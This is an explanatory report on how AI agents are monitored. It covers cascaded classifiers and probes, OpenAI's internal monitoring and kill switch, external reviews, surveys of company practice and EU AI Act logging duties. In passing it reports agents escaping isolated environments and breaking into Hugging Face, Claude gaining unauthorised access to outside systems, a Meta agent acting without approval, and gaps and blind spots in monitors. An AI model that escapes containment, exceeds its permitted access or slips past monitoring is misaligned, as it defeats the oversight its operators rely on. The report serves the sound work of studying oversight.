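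The idea of running a check that needs little computing power, then a more demanding one on whatever the first flags, is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, traces it to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on recognising objects in images. Anthropic used this method to search its records for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. People spending five minutes on each of these would have needed about 770,000 hours. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

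The two-check calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If the company used the same model with similar instructions for both, the second check might confirm most of the false alarms and leave staff with thousands of alerts.

The 90% figure is also hard to verify. With one check, the ten missed faults are among about 990,000 runs that raised no alert. Staff would have to read about 99,000 of those to find one, which would take over 8,000 hours. Companies can instead plant known faults and count how many the monitor catches, as Mohammadi did with the simulated support desk. But people can only plant faults they have thought of, so the monitor may do worse on real ones.

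### How Anthropic cut the cost of its classifiers

Programs that read every run also use computing power. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, to screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that the first version of these classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get past Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs.

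Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how the company made the system cheaper:

1. They replaced separate checks of the request and the reply with one classifier that read both together. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often, but the cost rose by half.
2. They put a smaller model in front, at about a third of the cost of the larger one. It read everything and passed on about 10% of the traffic.
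3. They replaced the smaller model with a probe, which passed on about 5.5%. For those conversations, the system combined the probe's score with the larger classifier's.

| System | Computing cost (earlier version = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 test attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One combined classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
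| Small model, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger model | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

If the earlier version added 23.7% to the computation required, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%. The probe adds so little because it uses activations the model has already computed. In an example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each token, while a small separate model needs about 8 billion. Some of the saving came from switching to a newer version of the larger classifier, which cut that classifier's computation by two-thirds, rather than from checking in two stages.

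Anthropic says refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from an earlier study. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the two versions side by side, the earlier one refused 0.073% of live requests, so the fall was closer to a third. The probe also improved accuracy, because its mistakes and the larger classifier's overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

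Companies may not be able to monitor agents with only 1% more computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that also starts with probes and passes suspicious activity to AI investigators, which use more computing. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing it monitors. One likely reason is that the investigators read an agent's whole sequence of actions, which is longer than a single exchange about weapons. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips that reviews several companies' screening systems, concludes that nearly every saving in time or computing means a loss elsewhere.

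A deployer can use fixed rules as the cheap first stage, since it can't put a probe inside Claude. The shop's software could pick out every run that included a refund or a mention of a return date and have an AI model read only those.

### What AI companies report about their own agents

AI companies use agents heavily themselves and have better access to the models than any customer. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored its internal coding agents with one of its most capable models, which reviewed 99.9% of internal coding traffic, including the agents' reasoning. It said serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

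According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of runs in five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming by a model. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them in deliberate tests by staff. Reviewing these alerts, about seven a day, would take roughly half an hour daily at five minutes each. Either the monitor has a false alarm rate far below 1%, or it rates most doubtful cases as less than moderate.

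OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every problem that employees reported separately, as well as others they had not reported. This is encouraging but not a hard test, since employees are most likely to report faults that are easy to see.

The 99.9% figure covered coding agents, and OpenAI watched some of its other agents less closely. In July 2026, agents in a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and other work in which models used tools. It has since extended the monitoring requirement to all such training and testing of its more capable models.

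METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer. METR estimated that the monitoring covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic up to 21 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). At that coverage, a monitor that catches 90% of faults in the runs it checks would catch only 68% to 85% of all faults. The researchers also found flaws in the system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

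METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the company intends. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

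METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it didn't test the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says nothing was removed and the conclusions stayed the same.

### From the fault to the stop

Meta's two-hour data exposure in March 2026 began when an internal agent gave a wrong answer to an employee's routine query. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reports that an engineer followed the agent's guidance and exposed a large amount of company and user data to employees who should not have had access. The exposure triggered a "Sev 1" alert, one of Meta's serious incident levels. Meta said the data did not leave the company.

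The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) adds that the agent acted without approval, though an AI wrote that summary. Neither account says whether a monitor detected the exposure or an employee happened to see data they shouldn't have.

OpenAI's current targets are shorter. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the agent could continue for an hour after the system first detected the problem.

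Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a faster response in September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of July's Hugging Face incident through its new system. In that replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case, because OpenAI already knew about that incident when it expanded the system.

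Stopping the agent takes additional time. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. Each research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether that job still has permission to continue. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, says the delay arises because the software stores recent results of this check instead of repeating it every time. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests.

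The 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to intervene, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The job's other software may also keep running without the model. Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems, not its customers' agents. An agent as fast as the shop's, which spent 11 seconds on the lamp complaint, could finish three more refunds in 35 seconds.

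An automatic pause would remove the wait for a human decision. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September OpenAI recommended automatic pauses for serious alerts during training, along with a message to the person on call. A commercial deployer would have to be more selective, because pausing a run for every alert in the earlier example would interrupt almost 10,000 sound runs a day.

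Some faults go unnoticed for much longer. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026, but the company found it only in August because its first search had missed some of the transcripts. Monitors can also develop gaps. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. A monitor with a gap raises fewer alerts, which can be mistaken for a drop in faults. Planting a known fault every day would reveal such a gap sooner.

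### Limits instead of monitoring

Srikumar and Nguyen consider the objection that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. The objection holds for the shop's refunds, because a £50 cap in the payment tool works better than a monitor that catches 90% of overpayments afterwards. With the cap, nobody has to review alerts either.

Limits also raise the cost of monitoring per fault found. If better limits prevented half of the large company's 100 daily faults, the monitor would raise 45 true alerts and still about 10,000 false ones. Staff would spend almost as many hours on review as before, so the cost per fault found would rise from £168 to about £335.

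If Knowles's account is right, the agent in the Meta incident gave bad advice and an engineer carried it out. Tighter limits on the agent's own access to data would not have stopped the engineer. That would support Srikumar and Nguyen's reply that limits stop only the failures somebody predicted. Similarly, a limit could not prevent the shop's agent from giving a wrong return date unless it stopped the agent from answering questions about returns, which is part of its job.

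Limits can also fail without anyone realising. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. OpenAI's monitor caught a similar error in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining isolated environments, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring, so that one can catch what another misses.

The reply is weaker for monitors that use only fixed rules, since someone must also predict the faults those rules are meant to catch. An AI model that compares each run with the policy is more likely to notice a fault nobody predicted, as is an employee who reads a few runs at random. With the refund cap built into the payment tool, the shop's monitor could mainly check what the agent tells customers.

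## How widely agents are monitored: the AI Agent Index and company surveys

Nobody has counted how many commercial agents have a working monitor, or how many of their runs anyone checks. The AI Agent Index records what customers of 30 agent products can see and stop, and several surveys have asked companies whether they monitor their agents. The surveys suggest that about two-thirds of companies with agents monitor them in some way, but probably fewer than half can tell whether the agents' answers are good. Companies that sell monitoring tools or agent software commissioned all of these surveys.

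### How the Index works

The Index records 45 facts about each product. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were general-purpose, open to the public and usable without engineering skills. Each product also had to pass at least one test of importance, such as having a developer worth $1 billion or more, so the Index includes few small suppliers. Thirteen of the 30 are business platforms, such as Salesforce's Agentforce and HubSpot's Breeze, twelve are chat products, and five operate a web browser, phone or computer.

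Seven researchers filled in the 1,350 entries. Each answered certain categories of question for all 30 products, which helped keep the standard consistent, and a second researcher reviewed every entry. They worked from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and opened accounts where they could, but they ran no tests. Developers had four weeks to correct the results. Only 23% replied, and they made substantive comments on four of the 30 products.

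The results describe the products as of 31 December 2025. In June 2026 the AI Agent Index website still listed the 2025 edition as current. The researchers kept only nine fields unchanged from the 2024 edition, so readers can learn little about whether monitoring has improved by comparing the two.

### What customers can see and stop

| What public documents show | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed traces of actions, with the model's reasoning visible | 10 |
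| Summaries of the reasoning, without detailed traces of tool calls | 6 |
| A mode for watching critical actions live | 5 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous running with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |

With a detailed trace, the online shop in the invented example could reconstruct the £80 refund, while a summary might include only a complaint about a damaged lamp. For many of the business platforms, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public documents whether customers can examine individual runs.

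Usage monitoring covers only how much a customer uses a product, so it is less important than it sounds. The shop could learn from it that its monthly allowance had nearly run out, but nothing about refunds. Claude Code was the only product with public information in all eight of the Index's safety fields, yet under usage monitoring the Index lists only that users can see how much context they have used, meaning how much text the model is handling.

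The four autonomous products with no documented way to stop them were Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If the shop used such a platform, it could not stop the refunds without also stopping the answers to delivery questions.

Whether people are told that they are dealing with an AI affects monitoring, because outsiders notice many of an agent's faults. If a hotel manager receives a false offer of a 30% discount from a shop's agent and thinks a salesperson wrote it, the manager may complain about a dishonest employee. The shop would then question its sales staff instead of checking the agent. Business platforms generally leave this disclosure to the deployer.

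### Undocumented features may still exist

The researchers wrote "None" if they had confirmed that a feature didn't exist and "None found" if they had found no public information about it. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or 17%. In the safety fields, which cover matters such as testing and known incidents, 56% of entries were empty, and 66% were empty for business platforms.

A developer may describe its platform's stop button only in a manual for paying customers, or in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two the researchers covered. It may also keep internal records that it never mentions publicly. Because so few developers commented, the Index probably understates what the products could do, and some products, including HubSpot's, have changed since.

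The Index could also make a product look better than it is. Because the Index is compiled without testing the products, a documented stop button counts even if it takes ten minutes to work or lets queued emails go out. A buyer can guard against both mistakes by asking the supplier to stop a running agent in a demonstration.

A product's features also don't show whether its customers use them.

### How many companies monitor their agents

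New Relic, which sells observability software, ran its 2026 survey with the research firm Enterprise Technology Research. The survey covered 2,575 IT and engineering leaders and practitioners worldwide. Under30CEO, a business site that reported on the survey's financial services edition, says 44% of respondents overall and 38% of those in finance monitored agentic systems. It also reports that 22% of financial firms ran agents with no monitoring. *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast* (Young, 2026) reports that a quarter of all organisations did so.

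Many of the 56% of companies that don't monitor agents have no agents. If every company that monitors agents has some in production, and the 44% and the 25% don't overlap, then 69% of companies have agents and 64% of those monitor them. The same calculation for finance gives 60% with agents, 63% of which monitor them. Financial firms seem less likely than other companies to have agents, but about as likely to monitor the ones they have. The finance figures come from only 278 people, so they could be off by five or six percentage points even if the sample was random.

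The 69% is well above the 53% that KPMG found among large US companies, so some respondents may have counted fairly simple tools as agents. Young also reports that 25% of organisations either haven't deployed agentic AI or don't plan to monitor it. Because this figure combines the two groups, it doesn't show how many organisations have agents they don't plan to monitor.

Of the respondents, 77% expected to monitor agentic systems within a year. Past results don't show such growth, which gives some reason for doubt. Express Computer's *Costly outages push financial services firms to double down on observability* reported that 54% of organisations in New Relic's previous survey used AI monitoring. In the 2026 survey, 47% monitored AI applications, and the share in finance fell from 50% to 42%. Companies probably didn't stop monitoring. The later survey had a different sample, and it separated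 AI applications from agentic systems, which may have changed how people answered.

Splunk, an observability company owned by Cisco, asked more about the quality of monitoring. For *Splunk State of Observability 2026*, which Cisco published in October, Oxford Economics surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff in ten countries in February and March. Of these, 87% called monitoring AI a priority, but 56% couldn't measure things such as the quality of a model's responses.

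Splunk's respondents were more confident about hallucinations (statements a model has made up), with 58% saying they were effective at seeing them. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% said they could see hallucinations effectively but couldn't measure response quality. That is possible, since an employee may catch made-up facts by reading replies without scoring them, but it also suggests that some respondents overrated themselves.

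Kore.ai, which sells software for building and running agents, published the most alarming figures. It surveyed more than 400 IT leaders who were already running agents. According to IT Brew, 70% believed their agents lacked proper visibility and that they could not identify failures, and 82% said agents were taking consequential actions without proper human oversight. Reversing agents' improper actions had been expensive for 93%. If all respondents answered both questions, at least 63% said both that they couldn't identify failures and that they had paid to reverse some, so they presumably meant that they miss some failures, not all.

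| Survey | Who answered | Monitoring | Lack of monitoring or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Relic, all industries | 2,575 IT and engineering staff | 44% monitor agentic systems | 25% run agents with no monitoring |
| New Relic, finance | 278 of the same respondents | 38% monitor agentic systems | 22% run agents with no monitoring |
| Splunk | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff | 58% see hallucinations effectively | 56% can't measure response quality |
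| Kore.ai | Over 400 IT leaders with agents | No comparable figure | 70% lack proper visibility |

### Why the results differ

Neither New Relic's announcement nor Cisco's press release gives the wording of the questions or defines monitoring. Suppose the invented shop sends its support agent's traces to an observability product, with an alarm for failed requests, but nobody checks what the agent tells customers. A salesperson has also started a prospecting agent without informing the shop's engineer. The engineer could truthfully give answers that put the shop on both sides of the table:

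| Subject | Engineer's answer | Where the shop would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the shop monitors agentic systems | Yes, the support agent | New Relic's 44% |
| Whether it has agents with no monitoring | No, as far as the engineer knows | Outside New Relic's 25% |
| Whether it can measure response quality | No | Splunk's 56% |
| Whether agents take consequential actions without proper oversight | Yes, refunds | Kore.ai's 82% |

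Only the second answer is wrong, and the engineer can't know that. Surveys of IT staff will therefore tend to miss the agents least likely to be monitored.

The word "proper" is also open to interpretation. An engineer may be satisfied with an alarm for failed requests, while a more cautious colleague would require a person to approve every refund. Kore.ai's wording encourages the stricter reading, because hardly anyone believes their company's oversight is perfect.

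The sponsors all have similar interests. New Relic and Splunk sell more if companies believe they lack monitoring, and Kore.ai's marketing chief told IT Brew that governance can't be an afterthought. Hiring an outside research firm makes invented answers unlikely, but the sponsor still helps choose the questions and the headline results. Young, for example, concludes that organisations that monitor what they have built move faster and pay less. The finance results don't fit this conclusion well. Financial firms were less likely than the wider group to monitor AI applications or agents, yet a smaller share had high-impact outages every week (30% against 36%), and they found problems in 35 minutes rather than 41. Outages are also a weak test of whether monitoring agents is worth the money, because an agent that gives customers the wrong return date doesn't cause an outage.

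A survey by Dataiku, which sells software for building AI systems, found that most UK firms had seen an agent misbehave in a way that affected their business or customers (Cawley, 2026, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*). "Gone rogue" could mean anything from a mistaken refund to a public attack on a programmer. Companies can only report incidents they notice, so better monitoring could raise Dataiku's figure, just as it may have raised the number of companies that told Sinch they had withdrawn an agent.

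Small businesses are largely missing from New Relic's results. The average organisation in its survey lost about $74 million a year to high-impact outages, so many respondents must work for very large companies. A business with ten employees is less likely to have an observability product or staff to run it, though it may have only one agent to monitor.

### What the figures support

According to New Relic's figures, roughly 60% to 65% of companies with agents have some monitoring for them. This probably overstates how widely agents are monitored, since a company counts if it monitors just one agent, and agents it doesn't know about are left out.

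The share of companies that can judge an agent's work is between 30% (the remainder after Kore.ai's 70%) and 58% (those in Splunk's survey who said they could see hallucinations effectively). Splunk's question on response quality gives 44%, which seems the most believable of the three figures because the question is about a specific ability, though it may include companies that have no agents.

None of the surveys measured the share of agents or runs that a monitor covers, so a bank that monitors one of its 200 agents counts the same as one that monitors all of them. Anthropic's figures on human involvement come from real traffic, but they don't measure this share either, because they leave out later checks.

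### Who is responsible for an agent

*AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 38% of Splunk's respondents had no clearly defined ownership and accountability for monitoring AI. Palmer attributes much of the confusion to agents spanning software engineering, infrastructure, web development and security. Mark Woods, a technical adviser at Splunk, told Palmer that when everyone is responsible for agent observability, nobody takes responsibility for it. For example, when the shop's agent gives customers the wrong return date, the engineers see no errors and the security staff see no intrusion, while customer service staff know the policy but may not have access to the traces.

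Palmer's article gives another 42% figure, for the share of respondents who said their main challenge in observing AI was that a different team was responsible for it. This is less worrying than it looks, because that team may be doing the job well and the respondent may only lack access to its records. But where no team is clearly responsible, an alert may not reach anyone who has to act on it.

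The records are often split across tools too. Young reports that the average organisation is going from about four observability tools to five, probably because companies are adding specialised tools for AI. An investigator might need one tool to read the agent's trace and another to find the payment. In Splunk's survey, 81% of respondents said monitoring AI had increased collaboration between observability and security staff, but neither group is likely to know the shop's returns policy.

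*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 62% of IT professionals in the Splunk survey used agents to diagnose outages. Most found AI helpful for detecting problems, but Palmer notes that 14% said agents had made problems harder to detect and resolve, partly because staff had to double-check the agents' answers.

The owner should be a named person who knows what the agent is supposed to do and has the authority to stop it. In the shop, that would probably be the head of customer service, with an engineer to set up the alerts. Under30CEO recommends pausing any agent without a clear owner until somebody takes responsibility for it. That would work in a small company, but in a large one a department that fears losing its agent might not mention it.

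### Agents missing from the list

A company needs a list of its agents before it can work out what share of them it monitors. Suppose the IT department lists 12 agents and monitors nine, which gives 75% coverage. It then checks software bills and the apps connected to employees' email, and finds eight more agents, none of them monitored. Coverage is now nine out of 20, or 45%. The company's monitoring hasn't changed, but it would report lower coverage in a survey than a similar company that never searched.

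Such agents are easy to miss because other departments can set them up on ready-made platforms without asking IT.

Under30CEO suggests that small companies keep a one-page list of each agent's name, owner, purpose and last review date, and check monthly that each agent's permissions still match its job. The list would be more useful in an emergency if it also included the account each agent uses and the steps for switching it off. An employee who sees 40 cancelled orders could then find out which agent cancelled them and stop it.

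Outsiders can do little to help a company find its missing agents. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 products published stable technical details that let a website recognise them. Six used the same kind of browser identification as Chrome, so their visits could pass for a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, which lets a website check the signature against a published key. A wholesaler could use the signature to show that ChatGPT Agent, not a human buyer, placed a disputed order, but would still need the customer's account to learn who was using the agent.

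### Safeguards left to the deployer

The business platforms in the Index are meant for people without engineering skills, but they leave many of the safeguards to those users. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offered optional modules for restricting what an agent does and published little about built-in protection. Seven of the 13 business platforms described ways to set up such restrictions but no way to isolate the agent from other systems. Nine of the 30 products in the full Index documented no such restrictions.

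Platforms have a reasonable defence, because they can't anticipate every use. HubSpot can't know, for example, that the shop gives hotels a 10% discount. Staufer and colleagues describe a deployed agent as a joint product of the platform and the business that uses it, in which neither can fully see what the other contributed. The shop can't inspect the model, but it has to do some of the work because the platform doesn't know its policies.

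The deployer may also have to pay for the records. In Splunk's survey, 57% of respondents said their monitoring data cost more than the infrastructure it monitors. That figure covers ordinary software as well as agents, and Splunk used it to promote better cost control. Records of short agent runs should cost very little, but an IT department that already finds its monitoring bill too high may not check the price closely before refusing to add another system.

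The platform's default settings matter most when the person setting up the agent doesn't know what to ask for. A salesperson who wants more meetings with hotels is unlikely to look for a setting that records traces. Without knowing anything about the shop's discounts, the platform could record traces by default and require a named owner before the agent's first run.

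## Required records: the EU AI Act's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep logs only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which excludes most commercial agents. For most high-risk systems, the duty starts to apply in December 2027. Of five common types of agent (support, sales, trading, content and credit assessment), only the credit agent is covered. For the others, companies mainly have to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI or reading its work.

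### Who has to do what

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended purpose appears in the Act's Annex III. That list covers particular uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services.

In the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider of a ready-made agent is usually the platform company, such as Salesforce, rather than the company that runs the underlying model. Individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes don't count as deployers.

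| Article | Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider of a high-risk system | Build it so that it can record events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Provider of a high-risk system | Design it so that people can understand, override and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Provider of a high-risk system | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
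| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Monitor it, have competent people oversee it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 50(1) | Provider of a system that interacts with people | Make sure people know it is an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(2) | Provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
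| 50(4) | Deployer | Label deepfakes and certain published text | 2 August 2026 |

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. Older systems had an extra four months to start marking their output, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. That period has just ended, so the disclosure and marking duties now apply in full, while the logging duty is a year away.

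High-risk systems already on the market may remain exempt for longer. The Act applies to them only if their design later changes significantly, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains. It is unclear whether moving an agent to a newer model would count as such a change.

### How the duties apply to five agents

| Agent | Logging duty | Disclosure duty |
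|---|---|---|
| Customer support | No | Yes |
| Sales outreach | No | Yes, unless a person reviews and sends each email |
| Retail trading | No | Little or none, if the customer obviously knows it is an AI |
| Content | No | Yes for replies to people, and for some articles |
| Credit assessment | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, if it deals with applicants directly |

Annex III doesn't cover ordinary customer service, so the invented online shop's support agent isn't high-risk. Customers must still be told that it is an AI no later than their first exchange with it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), neither a notice in the terms and conditions nor calling the agent an "assistant" is enough. The Commission also expects reminders during the conversation in riskier settings, such as complaints handling.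 These transparency rules don't require anyone to record the £80 refund.

The disclosure duty also applies when a sales agent writes first. One of the European Commission's examples is an agent's email with an AI label at the top. Recipients are entitled to this disclosure even when they are acting for a company, as a hotel's purchasing manager would be. No label is needed if an employee properly reviews each email and sends it as the manager's main contact, but it isn't enough that an employee could review it. The duty would therefore apply to emails sent using HubSpot's "Send without review" setting. The Act makes the provider responsible for disclosure, but Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms generally left it to the deployer.

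The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems don't treat buying shares or margin trading (investing with borrowed money) as essential services, so an agent that trades for an ordinary investor is not high-risk. The duty to disclose that a system is an AI doesn't apply when this is obvious, as it should be to a customer who has just chosen a model and named the agent. The Commission still expects agents to identify themselves at key steps, such as asking for authorisation. But if the agent makes 50 unwanted purchases without asking, the Act doesn't require a log of them. Any duty to record those orders comes from financial rules.

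Deployers must label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Ordinary product descriptions don't count, but an article on the shop's website about whether old lamps cause fires probably would, because it concerns consumer safety. The shop could omit the label if a person had reviewed the article and someone held editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject and check the facts, and the exemption is lost if an AI makes substantive changes after sign-off. The two minutes per post in the shop's earlier budget would rarely be enough for this review. If the agent replies to a customer's public review, the duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI probably applies too.

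Annex III lists AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness or sets their credit score as high-risk. A lender can't avoid this classification by adding human approval. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't avoid it either, because the European Commission treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Agents that only help applicants fill in forms, handle complaints about refusals, detect fraud or assess companies are outside this category. Answering questions about payment dates would not make Klarna's assistant high-risk, but an agent that decided whether a shopper could have a loan would be high-risk.

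Some of the agents described earlier would fall under other areas of Annex III if companies used them in the EU. Asymbl's agent screens job candidates and Luna hires shop staff, so both would probably be high-risk under the employment heading.

### What officials have said about agents

The Act has no separate category for agents. European Commission officials argue in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the existing definitions are broad enough to cover them, but call their thinking on agents "only preliminary". They also say that the Act's bans on harmful manipulation apply to agents, and that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help bring it under the stricter rules for the most powerful models.

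The European Commission's guidelines on disclosure contain the most detailed advice. The Commission wants agents to reveal that they are AI and whom they are acting for. If the developers of MJ Rathbun's software had built in this disclosure, Scott Shambaugh might have learned who was behind the attack on him. But Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could reject the Commission's broader reading.

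The guidelines on high-risk systems are still a draft. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### Which steps count as events

Article 12 requires logs of events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use (Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Article 12*). It doesn't list the steps that an agent must record. The Act gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

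Suppose a lender's agent reads a loan application, fetches a credit report, asks a second agent to work out the applicant's income, and then calculates a score. The applicant earns €3,000 a month, but the second agent reads this as €3,000 a year, and the lender refuses the loan. An investigator with a log of only the application and the score could see that the refusal was surprising, but would need the exchange between the two agents to find the cause. The broad purposes in Article 12 favour recording that exchange, but the lender could argue that the application and the score are enough.

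Engineers have suggested fuller lists of what to log. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends logging each inference event, which occurs each time a model produces an output, along with details of the data behind the model. An agent that goes through the loop ten times would create at least ten such events. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that even records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. If a loan officer approved the mistaken refusal in two seconds, the log would need to show what the officer saw and for how long.

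Technical standards could settle some of this, but they are late. In May, European standards bodies circulated a draft standard for AI logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* explains that the draft covers how companies should use risk management to identify which events to log, and which events deployers need for monitoring. Two lenders that followed the standard could still record different events if they assessed their risks differently.

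The draft refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for further guidance. That standard had reached its final draft by June, when Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither standard was finished. At the start of the year, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* listed June 2027 as the publication date for the European version. If that date holds, companies will have less than six months to apply it before the logging duty begins.

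### Who is the provider of an assembled agent

A lender might build its credit agent from a general-purpose platform, an OpenAI model, and several MCP servers. The Act assigns most of the logging work to the provider, which here could be either the lender or the platform's vendor.

If the platform clearly excludes credit assessment in all its manuals and marketing, a lender that uses it to assess credit has changed the system's intended purpose. The lender then becomes the provider and has to meet Articles 12, 14 and 19 itself. But if the platform advertises its agents for almost any task, the European Commission's draft treats credit assessment as part of their intended purpose. The platform would then be the provider of a high-risk system, even if a line in its terms of service excluded such uses.

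A lender that becomes the provider may not be able to produce the logs. The Act's six-month minimum retention period applies only to logs under a company's control, and the platform may keep the detailed trace. Article 25(4) addresses this by requiring suppliers of tools and components for high-risk systems to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access they will give it. It exempts free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models. Many public MCP servers are free code on GitHub, so a lender could depend on one whose author has no duty under Article 25(4) to make such an agreement.

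*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission intended to publish guidelines on these responsibilities in 2026. The Commission was still preparing them in May.

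### One overseer, thousands of runs

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to spot anomalies, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

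Neither article limits how many runs one person can oversee. If a lender's agent handles 3,000 applications a day and staff spend five minutes on each, the reviews take 250 hours, a full day's work for about 31 people. The lender would probably prefer staff to review only borderline cases, alerts and a random sample. The Act seems to allow this, since it requires oversight to suit the risks and the system's level of autonomy. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions.

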